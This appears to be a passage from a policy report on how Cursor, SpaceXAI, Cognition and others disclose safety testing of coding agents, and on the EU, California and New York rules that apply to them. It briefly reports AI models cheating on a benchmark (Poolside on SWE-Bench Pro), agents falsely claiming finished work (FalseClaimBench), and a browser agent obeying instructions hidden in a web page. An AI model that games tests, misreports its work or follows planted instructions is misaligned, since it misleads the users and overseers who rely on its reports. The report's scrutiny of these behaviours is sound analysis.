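The Grok 4.5 card mentions Cursor's data only in a footnote, which discloses "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data". The launch publicity gave the data much more prominence. According to *Model Drop*, the companies trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with codebases and software tools. The two descriptions are compatible, but the footnote gives no indication of the scale.

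"Workflow data" could mean a log of which buttons people pressed, or it could include their source code. Trillions of tokens seems like far too much for button logs alone. Removing names from code also wouldn't hide everything sensitive in it. For example, a bank's fraud-detection rules would be just as valuable to a competitor without the bank's name on them. SpaceXAI doesn't explain what the anonymization removed, whose sessions it used or whether customers could opt out. Cursor's privacy documents may explain some of this, but the search didn't cover them.

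In its launch post, quoted by *Model Drop*, Cursor disclosed that "an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase was accidentally included in training". Cursor therefore left CursorBench, which draws on that codebase, out of the launch results. Cursor deserves credit for admitting the mistake, but customers will want to know what kept their own private code from being included the same way.

The mistake may have affected the next model too. Cursor promised to remove the snapshot from future training data, but this wouldn't undo its effect on a model that had already been trained on it. Grok 4.6 started from the Grok 4.5 checkpoint, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI reports CursorBench 3.2 first among its coding results, and the model beat every other model tested. SpaceXAI doesn't mention the earlier contamination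 there, or say whether Cursor had replaced the affected tasks.

SpaceXAI's training summary for the European Union covers more than the card does. In it, SpaceXAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and confirms that it trained on data from users of its products. But it mentions Cursor's workflow data only as part of the extra training for Grok 4.6, even though the Grok 4.5 card had already disclosed such data for Grok 4.5. It describes the private datasets it obtained from other companies mostly as images and custom collections. Readers can't tell from the summary how much of Grok 4.5's training came from programmers' sessions.

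xAI was already vague about such data before it worked with Cursor, at least by one outside measure. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives it zero for disclosing the main sources of usage data in its training.

### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026, and this time the card has the same date. SpaceXAI revised it five days later and added a changelog listing corrected results for HackerBench, self-harm and honesty under pressure. The changelog doesn't include the old figures, so readers can't see how large the errors were.

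SpaceXAI now refers readers to its Frontier AI Framework for the biology thresholds, but still doesn't list them beside the scores. It gave outside evaluators a version of the model without restrictions and reports that they confirmed its hacking results, but it doesn't name the evaluators. A new test measures whether the agent fixes security holes in a codebase without adding others. Grok 4.6 scored 58.7%, up from 49.4% for Grok 4.5.

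Compliance under the standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6, but on StrongREJECT, another jailbreak suite, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The increase is easy to miss because SpaceXAI writes that the new model "generally refuses more reliably". SpaceXAI also removed FalseClaimBench, so customers can't tell whether Grok 4.6 is more or less honest than Grok 4.5 about finished work.

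The table applies the ten questions to both cards.

| Question | Grok 4.5 card | Grok 4.6 card |
|---|---|---|
| Version and harness | Final version; harness named for some tests; safeguards in Cursor unclear | Harness named for most tests; safeguards in Cursor still unclear |
| Starting point and training data | Broad categories; Cursor data in a footnote | More on the extra training; same footnote |
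| Dangerous capabilities | Hacking, biology and chemistry | Same areas, more tests |
| A result that would have changed the release | "Sub-threshold", with no threshold | Thresholds in a separate document |
| Planted instructions | No test reported | No test reported |
| Deleted or overwritten work | No test reported | No test reported |
| Cheating | Controls on one benchmark, no rate | No rate |
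| Honest final messages | 84.0% on FalseClaimBench | Test removed |
| Barriers to damage | Refusal and jailbreak rates; nothing on sandboxes or approvals | Similar, with more jailbreak tests |
| Outside testers | None named for safety | Unnamed for hacking; Scale AI for one refusal test |

Grok 4.7 apparently has a model card too. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers to an "official model card" that covers capabilities and safeguards, but four searches on 4 December 2026 didn't find it. Cursor says it trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI on a new, larger base, so test results for Grok 4.6 might not apply to it.

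The new practice doesn't seem to extend to Composer. A web search on 4 December, almost four months after SpaceX completed the purchase, found no card for Composer 2.5, though the search had the gaps already noted. Nobody searched separately for new cards for the older Composer models.

### Why Grok got a card and Composer didn't

Cursor could afford a few thousand test runs for a system card even before it had a large partner. Fortune (2026) puts its annualized revenue before the purchase at $4 billion and reports that 67% of the Fortune 500 used its tools. But Cursor may have lacked people with experience of writing system cards. SpaceXAI had a collection of tests and several earlier cards to work from.

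Legal status could explain more. SpaceXAI pretrained Grok 4.5 itself, while Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's model, and a law that depends on training compute could treat the two companies differently. xAI states in its framework that it complies with California's law. The card's date, 14 July, also fits this explanation because, according to *Model Drop*, SpaceXAI initially kept Grok 4.5 out of the EU and planned to offer it there from mid-July. But the timing could be a coincidence, and legal pressure wouldn't obviously lead a company to include something like FalseClaimBench.

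The parent firm's habits may be the best explanation, because they account for both the card and the delay. xAI had published cards for Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and the Grok 4 card was also late. But habit doesn't explain why SpaceXAI dropped the prompt-injection results. The habit may also be partly a response to the law, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The way SpaceXAI sells Grok could matter too. Composer is available only in Cursor's products, but other companies can build Grok 4.5 into their own software, which gives them more reason to ask for documentation. Shortly after the launch, the engineer Osmani wrote that he would "genuinely like to see those safeguards and that governance published". A few complaints like that, and customers whose compliance departments need a model card, might have been enough to get SpaceXAI to publish one.

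This one case can't show why Grok 4.5 got a model card, because several things changed at once. Compared with Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 had a different lead developer, a different origin, a wider market and possibly different legal duties. A new Composer model built on another company's open-weight model would be a better test. If SpaceX published a card for that model, the parent firm's practices would look more important than who did the pretraining. If it published a card for the next Grok but not for the new Composer, the law or the wider market would be the likelier explanation.

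## How common the gap is: other coding companies and surveys of agent documentation

Cursor and Cognition aren't unusual in publishing so little about risk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent AI agents and found agent-specific system cards for only four, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The 20 agents from other companies had none. But the survey doesn't cover Cursor, Windsurf or Devin, so it provides little evidence about their direct competitors.

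JetBrains, Poolside, Magic and Replit would be the obvious companies to compare with Cursor, Windsurf and Cognition. The search on 4 December 2026 didn't cover the documents these four publish with their models, so it is unclear whether they fit the pattern. Poolside's account of how its model cheated on SWE-Bench Pro does show that a smaller company can be frank about a failure. A fair comparison would also have to separate agents from models that only suggest the next few lines of code. A missing test of destructive actions matters much less for those models, because they can't run commands and a programmer sees each suggestion before accepting it.

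### Kuaishou's report on its coding agent

The Chinese video company Kuaishou also trains a coding agent and describes it in a document much like Cursor's. KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model that Kuaishou made by further training its own KAT-Coder-V1. Kuaishou first trained five specialist models, for fixing software, building web pages, using the command line, searching the web and general work. It then merged them into one model, which attempted tasks of every kind while the best specialist for each task graded its steps.

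Kuaishou is more open than Cursor about training data. It took more than 2 million examples from code changes that open-source projects had accepted, and built 30,000 tasks with working tests from over 8,000 projects. It also used Anthropic's Claude Code to generate examples of an agent exploring a codebase.

It also reports scores by harness, which Cursor and Cognition rarely do. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 79.6% in Claude Code, 74.8% in OpenCode and 72.8% in OpenClaw. If the harness alone can change a coding score by almost seven points, it could plausibly also change how often an agent obeys planted instructions.

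The engineering detail is as fine as Cursor's. A model like this one can give the same action a slightly different probability each time it processes the same text, and the noise makes training unstable. Kuaishou therefore runs each recorded attempt through the model *K* = 8 times and averages the results:

log π(*a*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ log π⁽ᵏ⁾(*a*)

If the errors are independent, this divides their standard deviation by √8, or about 2.8.

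Kuaishou had a panel of professional designers score web pages without knowing which model had made them. They rated landing pages on ten qualities, including typefaces, animation and how buttons respond to the mouse.

A check of Kuaishou's full report on 4 December 2026 found no risk evaluation. The check didn't cover the company's other pages. The report's evaluation chapter covers coding, agent tasks, visual design and general ability, but not whether the agent obeys planted instructions or deletes things it shouldn't. Kuaishou has plenty of data for such a test, because its training system records every request to the model and every sequence of tool calls. It could search those records for destructive commands.

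Cursor's report on Composer 2 and the main text of Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 also have no risk evaluation. Three reports are a small sample, but they suggest that companies writing technical reports for coding agents see risk as a subject for others to cover.

Kuaishou advertises that KAT-Coder-V2 works with more than ten coding harnesses, most of them made by other companies. The harness controls which commands need approval, so Kuaishou could say that preventing damage is the harness maker's job, and the harness maker could reply that it didn't train the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the same problem across the industry, where several companies each control part of an agent and none is clearly responsible for all of it.

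### How the AI Agent Index works

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products, which they found mainly with AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle vague instructions. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill and suitable for general work. The agent or its developer also had to be prominent, and a valuation of $1 billion was enough to meet that requirement.

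Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents that qualified. They used documentation, websites, demos, papers and policies, but ran no tests of their own. Each researcher handled particular fields across all the agents, which helps keep the judgments consistent. A second person reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to send corrections.

Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and impact: guardrails, sandboxing, the kinds of risk tested, the results of those tests, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. The researchers found nothing public for 135 of these 240 entries (56%). Across the whole index, they found nothing for 227 of 1,350 entries. If both counts use the same definition, only about 8% of the entries on other subjects were empty.

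The table shows how many agents had public information of each kind.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Defenses against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| System card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Outside testing | 3 |

One agent in six therefore has published safety results, although half had a published safety framework behind them. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer calls the imbalance between capabilities and safety "a weaker form of safety washing". The phrase may be a little harsh on companies that never claimed to have tested for these risks, but it fits those that publish broad safety principles without results.

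Companies that sell agents to businesses mostly treat safety as data security and compliance. HubSpot, for instance, had an outside firm try to break into its agent product but published neither the method nor the results. Security certificates such as SOC 2 are much more common than tests of how an agent behaves. A bank's security team will want the certificate, but it covers how a company handles data, not whether the agent follows instructions in a source file comment.

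Perplexity resembles Cursor more closely. It has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, its browser agent. In 2025 security researchers showed that they could make Comet carry out instructions hidden in a web page. Perplexity clearly had people who understood the problem, just as Cursor had people who could build a test for eager editing, but customers had no published result for Comet.

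### Agents with a system card somewhere behind them

In one respect, Cursor and Cognition leave their customers worse off than most companies in the index. Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If HubSpot publishes nothing about its agent's behavior, a customer can at least read OpenAI's system card for the underlying model. The card won't cover HubSpot's tools or settings, but it will cover OpenAI's tests of a model that HubSpot uses.

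Composer 2.5 and SWE-2 are retrained versions of Moonshot's models. The searches described earlier found no system card for them from Cursor or Cognition, and test results for the base models may not hold for the retrained versions.

The index also includes Moonshot's own agent, Kimi OK Computer. Staufer and colleagues found public information about it in only one of the eight safety fields, and only Manus did as badly. The entry covers the agent and not the Kimi models, so it doesn't prove that Moonshot left the models untested. It does suggest that a coding-tool company can't count on Moonshot to supply the missing documents.

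### What the first edition recorded for Devin

The first edition of the index is older but a better guide to coding agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 agents, most of which specialized in software engineering or in operating a computer, according to that edition's *Further Details* page. Some kind of documentation was public for 70.1% of the agents. Only six agents (9.0%) had public reports of safety testing by the developer, and five (7.5%) had reports of outside testing.

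The share rose from six agents in 67 to five in 30. Developers may have become more open, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they describe different groups. The second edition uses stricter criteria that favor large companies, which publish more.

Devin was one of the 67. The AI Agent Index's *Devin* entry lists "None" for both safety evaluations by the developer and outside red-teaming, and "Unknown" for safety policies. As safeguards, the entry records that Devin offers to wait for the user's confirmation on complex tasks and keeps logs of its work that users can read.

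The index came out in February 2025, when Devin ran on other companies' models, including OpenAI's o1. Cognition's lack of published risk tests therefore began before the SWE models. Cognition later became responsible for the model as well as the software around it.

In the second edition, "None" means that something definitely doesn't exist, while "None found" means only that the researchers couldn't find it. The "None" in the Devin entry comes from the first edition, and the entry doesn't show whether anyone at Cognition confirmed the absence.

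### Why Cursor, Windsurf and Devin have no entry

Staufer and colleagues considered all three products for the second edition of the AI Agent Index, along with Replit's agent, GitHub Copilot and several other coding tools. None made the final list of 30 on the index's website, which describes the market as of 31 December 2025. A web search on 4 December 2026 found no later edition.

The paper excludes agents that only do one kind of work and gives coding as an example, but it doesn't explain why each product was left out. Cursor, at least, wasn't too small to include, since SpaceX bought it for $60 billion the following year. JetBrains, Poolside and Magic aren't even on the list of candidates.

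It is hard to decide which coding tools belong in the index. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are all included, on the grounds that tools of this kind can do general work by writing and running code. The entry for Claude Code lists its advertised use as "Coding agent". Composer 2 can also run shell commands and search the web, so someone could use it to sort a folder of invoices too. The researchers had to limit the index somewhere, because filling in 45 fields per agent is a lot of work.

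The index's choice of agents still makes coding agents look better documented than they probably are, because the three it includes come from frontier developers, the companies that publish the most. Two of the three are among the four agents with their own system cards.

### What a filled field can contain

Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, but a filled field can contain very little. In its entry, which the paper prints in full as a sample, the fields for risks evaluated and for results both state only that the card for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 has a section on agentic misuse. The card may well contain good evidence, but the entry doesn't report what Anthropic found.

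The entry also blurs the distinction between agent and model cards, because the card it cites covers the model. The paper is inconsistent about which agents have their own cards. Its findings count four, including Claude Code and Codex, but a case study counts only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. By the case study's count, no coding agent in the index has its own card.

Known incidents are just as hard to interpret. Eight of the 30 agents have reported incidents or security concerns, including Claude Code, the best-documented agent, which attackers used in an espionage campaign. Such reports don't necessarily mean that an agent is more dangerous than others, because popular products attract more attackers and security researchers, and a company that investigates misuse will have more of it to report.

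Counting documents is still worthwhile because customers can't judge a test that nobody published. The count shows how rarely companies publish their tests, but it doesn't show which agents are safer.

### A transparency index without coding-tool companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known survey of model developers, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test and distribute their main model. None of the 13 is a coding-tool company, nor is any of the nine companies that the paper names as having declined or not replied.

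The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier, though most of the questions had changed. IBM scored 95, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, tied for last with 14. xAI's score predates its work with Cursor, but it gives some idea of the practices at the company Cursor was joining.

Several of the questions apply closely to the cases in this report. One is whether the developer names the model that its own was derived from. Composer 2 would have failed on launch day but passed within a week. Another is whether the developer publishes its risk evaluation at the model's release, and Grok 4.5's card came six days late. A third is how far the training data overlaps with the benchmarks used to test the model. No company answered that one adequately, so Cursor and Cognition are not unusual in lacking an adequate answer.

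A high score doesn't guarantee much about risk, however, because only five of the 100 questions belong to the group on risks. A company could fail all five and still score 95 by being open about its data, electricity use, prices and policies. Cursor's technical report would likewise earn points for explaining the training stages and methods in detail.

The companies that refused to take part gave reasons a coding-tool company might also give. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third that it was too busy. The second reason is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. The third is more believable, particularly for a small company that releases a model every few months.

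### Answers that companies give in private

Some of the missing information exists but isn't public. A company might test its agent for prompt injection and share the result with a bank that signs a confidentiality agreement. Neither index would record the result unless the company also agreed to publish it.

Asking companies for information seems to work, at least with those willing to talk. After Wan and colleagues sent the 13 companies their first scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions each, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. An index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering it.

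About 23% of the 30 companies contacted for the AI Agent Index responded in some form, and only four sent substantive comments. An empty field in the index might mean that the company ran no test, ran one and kept it private, or didn't answer the email.

Cursor and Cognition could have private results too, and a large customer should ask for them. But private results help only the customers who get them. Cursor might give a bank a prompt-injection score because the bank's contract is worth millions, while a three-person startup using the same model gets a link to the launch post. Even the bank would struggle to check the score, because no outside researcher could see the test or try to repeat it.

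## What the law requires of a company that retrains another company's model

For now, the law mostly won't force companies to answer the questions they have left open for the bank's security team. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on large AI models, but none of the duties described below would make a company publish how often its coding agent follows planted instructions.

Based on a rough estimate of its training compute, Composer 2.5 probably falls under the EU's rules, including the strictest ones, but is probably too small for California's law on frontier models and New York's version of it. A separate California law on training data doesn't depend on size and probably applies to both Cursor and Cognition.

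### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover a company that builds its own model into its own product, so Cursor can't avoid the rules by offering Composer only inside its own software.

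As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, which includes code. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above that compute threshold.

Since 2 August 2025, providers have had the following duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*:

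- They must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.
- They must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- They must publish a summary of the content they used for training.
- If they are based outside the EU, they must appoint a representative there.

Companies with models already on the market before that date, which could include Windsurf's SWE-1, have until 2 August 2027.

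Only the training summary has to be public. Test results go into the technical documentation, which the AI Office can request but the bank can't. The bank also isn't entitled to the documentation written for companies that build on the model, because it only uses the finished product.

Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities like those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider also has to test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

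The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Cursor's pre-purchase revenue of about $4 billion a year, 3% would be $120 million. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the enforcement powers for general-purpose models still began in August 2026.

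### When the modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible after one company modifies another's model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission tried to fill this gap with its guidelines of July 2025. It considers the modifier a provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, it asks whether

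*C*_modification > ⅓ × *C*_original

where *C* is training compute.

The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. For ordinary training, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters that process each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. When a company continues training the same model, *P* stays the same, so the test roughly compares numbers of tokens.

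Cognition's SWE-2 Flash could be a close case. Cognition continued the base model's pretraining on a few trillion tokens. If that means 3 trillion, this stage alone would exceed the threshold unless Thinking Machines had trained the base model on at least 9 trillion. Cognition's reinforcement learning would also count toward the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for original models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for those without it.

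Under the AI Act, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model only has to document its own changes and the data it added. For Composer, Cursor wouldn't have to explain what Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on. Moonshot may not have to write technical documentation if Kimi's license qualifies, because the Act exempts developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk. Even exempt developers have to publish a summary of their training data, so a customer who wanted to know what went into both stages of training would need a summary from each company.

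The European Commission didn't expect the rule to apply to many companies. Its FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and its guidelines describe the criterion as primarily forward-looking. But ten months after the guidelines came out, Cursor launched a model and said that its own training accounted for most of the compute used to build it.

### An estimate for Composer 2.5

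The calculation starts with Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot built Kimi K2.5.

1. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹², or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Cursor published a chart of where Composer 2.5's compute went. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026), a blog post from a company that runs AI workshops, lists the shares as 7.5% for Kimi K2, 7.5% for Kimi K2.5 and 85% for Cursor.
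3. If 3.0 × 10²⁴ is 7.5% of the total, the total is about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
4. Moonshot's two shares add up to 15%, so Cursor used 85/15, or about 5.7 times, as much compute as Moonshot.

| Rule | Threshold | Estimate for Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²⁵, above |
| EU, modifier becomes provider | One third of the original compute | 5.7 times the original, above |
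| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²⁵, above |
| California (SB 53) and New York (RAISE) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²⁵, below |

The 85% figure also appears in the chart caption in *介绍 Composer 2.5*, the Chinese-language version of Cursor's product page. The chart is an image, and the split between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 comes only from the blog post.

The conclusion doesn't depend on that split. Training the base model must have taken at least 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount used for Kimi K2. Even if that were the entire 15%, the total would be 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

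Composer 2 probably meets both EU tests too. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the model's compute. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, and the model's total was at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That minimum is only slightly above the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in companies' own estimates.

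None of this shows that Cursor has broken the law. Cursor could have notified the Commission and met every duty, and the public would see only the training summary. The searches on 4 December 2026 didn't cover EU training summaries, California training-data notices or safety frameworks from Cursor or Cognition, or regulators' statements about either company, so any of these could exist.

### How the estimate could be wrong

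Cursor doesn't say whether the "compute" in its percentages means FLOP, hours of chip time or money. If it means chip time, Cursor's share of the FLOP could be well below 85%, because generating text one token at a time tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

The estimate of Cursor's own training compute would have to be more than eight times too high for Composer 2.5 to fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have to be 17 times too high for Cursor's compute to fall below one third of Moonshot's.

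It is also unclear how much of the reinforcement learning compute counts toward the one-third test. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the European Commission counts nearly all the compute that improved the model, including compute used to make private synthetic data, even data the company later threw away. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the narrower definition may apply.

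Cursor could argue that this definition counts only the updates to its model, not the attempts at tasks that precede them. That probably wouldn't bring its compute below one third of Moonshot's total. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one, so if Cursor trained on every token it generated, the updates would make up about three quarters of the compute. To get below one third, Cursor would have had to generate nearly 50 tokens for every one it trained on. It also did continued pretraining, nearly all of which counts as updates.

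The Commission leaves out some other work, such as evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. If Cursor included them in its 85%, the figure under the Commission's method would be lower.

It remains unclear whether a coding model is general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines make exceptions for models that can do only a few things, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. Cursor could cite Aman Sanger's remark that Composer 2 wouldn't be able to write poems, although its base model is general-purpose. That argument looks weak, because the Commission wrote in an earlier set of answers that a model can be general-purpose even if a developer has tuned it for tasks in one field. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

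### What a customer would get from the EU rules

The part of the guidelines on modifiers and systemic risk applies when the base model already has systemic-risk status, which Kimi K2.5 probably doesn't have. Composer 2.5 would reach the threshold through the general rule, because the Commission counts the compute used to train inherited parameters in the new model's total.

Cursor could still contest the classification by showing that Composer 2.5 doesn't match the most advanced models. It has some evidence, such as Composer 2.5's score of 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.5. But Cursor's product page advertises "frontier-level coding", which would make the argument awkward. Cursor would bear the burden of proof, and the duties would continue to apply while the Commission considered the case. Cursor also couldn't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission doesn't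 accept them as proof that a model poses no systemic risk.

If Cursor lost, the AI Office could learn much more about Composer than customers can. Even then, the required tests might not cover the bank's main concern. An agent that can break into thousands of companies might be a systemic risk under the Act, but one that deletes a single bank's files is not.

The EU rules suit a model that changes several times a day. The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so Cursor wouldn't need to write new documentation for every checkpoint, but it would have to keep the existing documentation up to date. That documentation would be better than a system card published at launch if customers could read it.

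Customers may not hear about enforcement. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough. This approach may fix problems faster than litigation would, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is complying or still negotiating.

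### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law applies to companies that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

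When two companies train a model in turn, their combined compute determines whether the model is large enough for the law to apply, but it is not entirely clear which company has to comply. The most natural reading is that a company becomes a frontier developer if its own training takes someone else's model over the threshold.

California and the EU can therefore treat the same retraining differently. If a coding-tool company added 1 × 10²⁵ operations to a base model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵, the total would exceed California's threshold. But the company would have added only about 11% of the original compute, well below the one-third that would make it a provider under the EU's test. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added several times the original compute, far more than one-third, but the estimated total is only 40% of California's threshold.

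According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. If Grok 4.5 is large enough to count as a frontier model, a card published six days after its release would have missed this deadline, unless SpaceXAI had already posted the required information elsewhere.

The law requires more of companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Their reports must also summarize their assessments of those risks, give the results and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can meet the reporting requirements, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

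This would be a big improvement on a launch post. But SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, so a company could comply without testing whether its agent leaves a user's edits alone. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch" in its analysis.

A company can easily check a compute threshold before training begins, but compute is a crude guide to what the finished model can do. Hacking scores jumped from SWE-2 to SWE-2.1, for example, yet SB 53 would require a report on that jump only if SWE-2.1's total training had passed 10²⁶ operations.

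California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, so the law's scope could change. Cursor may exceed the compute threshold even under the current definitions. In its Composer 2.5 launch post, Cursor said the larger model it was training with SpaceXAI would use ten times more total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the new model would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, four times the threshold. With SpaceX as an affiliate, Cursor would almost certainly meet the revenue test too.

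### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't yet bind anyone on 4 December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

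The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. According to IRMI, the act has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. On the same estimate, Composer 2.5 would fall below the threshold and so outside the act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

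New York's version could still become the stricter of the two. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the act. If the office specified which tests a report must include, the reports could become more useful to customers than the statute alone guarantees.

### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

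AB 2013 is the law most likely to give customers public information about Composer and the SWE models. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians to post documentation about their training data. The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets covering twelve listed topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The duty doesn't depend on training compute, so Composer's size wouldn't exempt it.

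Cursor and Cognition both develop and sell such systems, so the law probably applies to them. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data used in Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed, but a notice on Cursor's legal pages could describe some of it. The bank should check those pages before concluding that Cursor has published nothing about the data.

xAI, now Cursor's sister company SpaceXAI, is trying to have the law struck down. It sued in December 2025, before it worked with Cursor. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that datasets are valuable because competitors don't know what is in them. It bases its case on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech,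 property and due process, among other rights.

The trade-secret argument has some force, because a detailed list of suppliers and datasets could save a competitor months of work. But AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, and SpaceXAI has since published one for Grok 4.5 under the EU's rules. That summary was vague about programmers' data, which suggests that a company can describe its training data publicly without revealing much that is useful to competitors, and that customers shouldn't expect to learn too much from these notices.

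Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he didn't rule the law constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Several groups have since filed briefs in support of the law. One of them, the Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the public needs more insight into systems that are becoming part of everyday life online.

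CAIDP, another supporter of the law, reports in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. In July, CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in the year. If xAI wins, customers could lose one of the few legal routes to finding out whose code went into a model like Composer. The EU would still require training summaries, but Cursor would have to publish one for Composer only if it counts as the model's provider.

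## The smallest disclosure that would be informative

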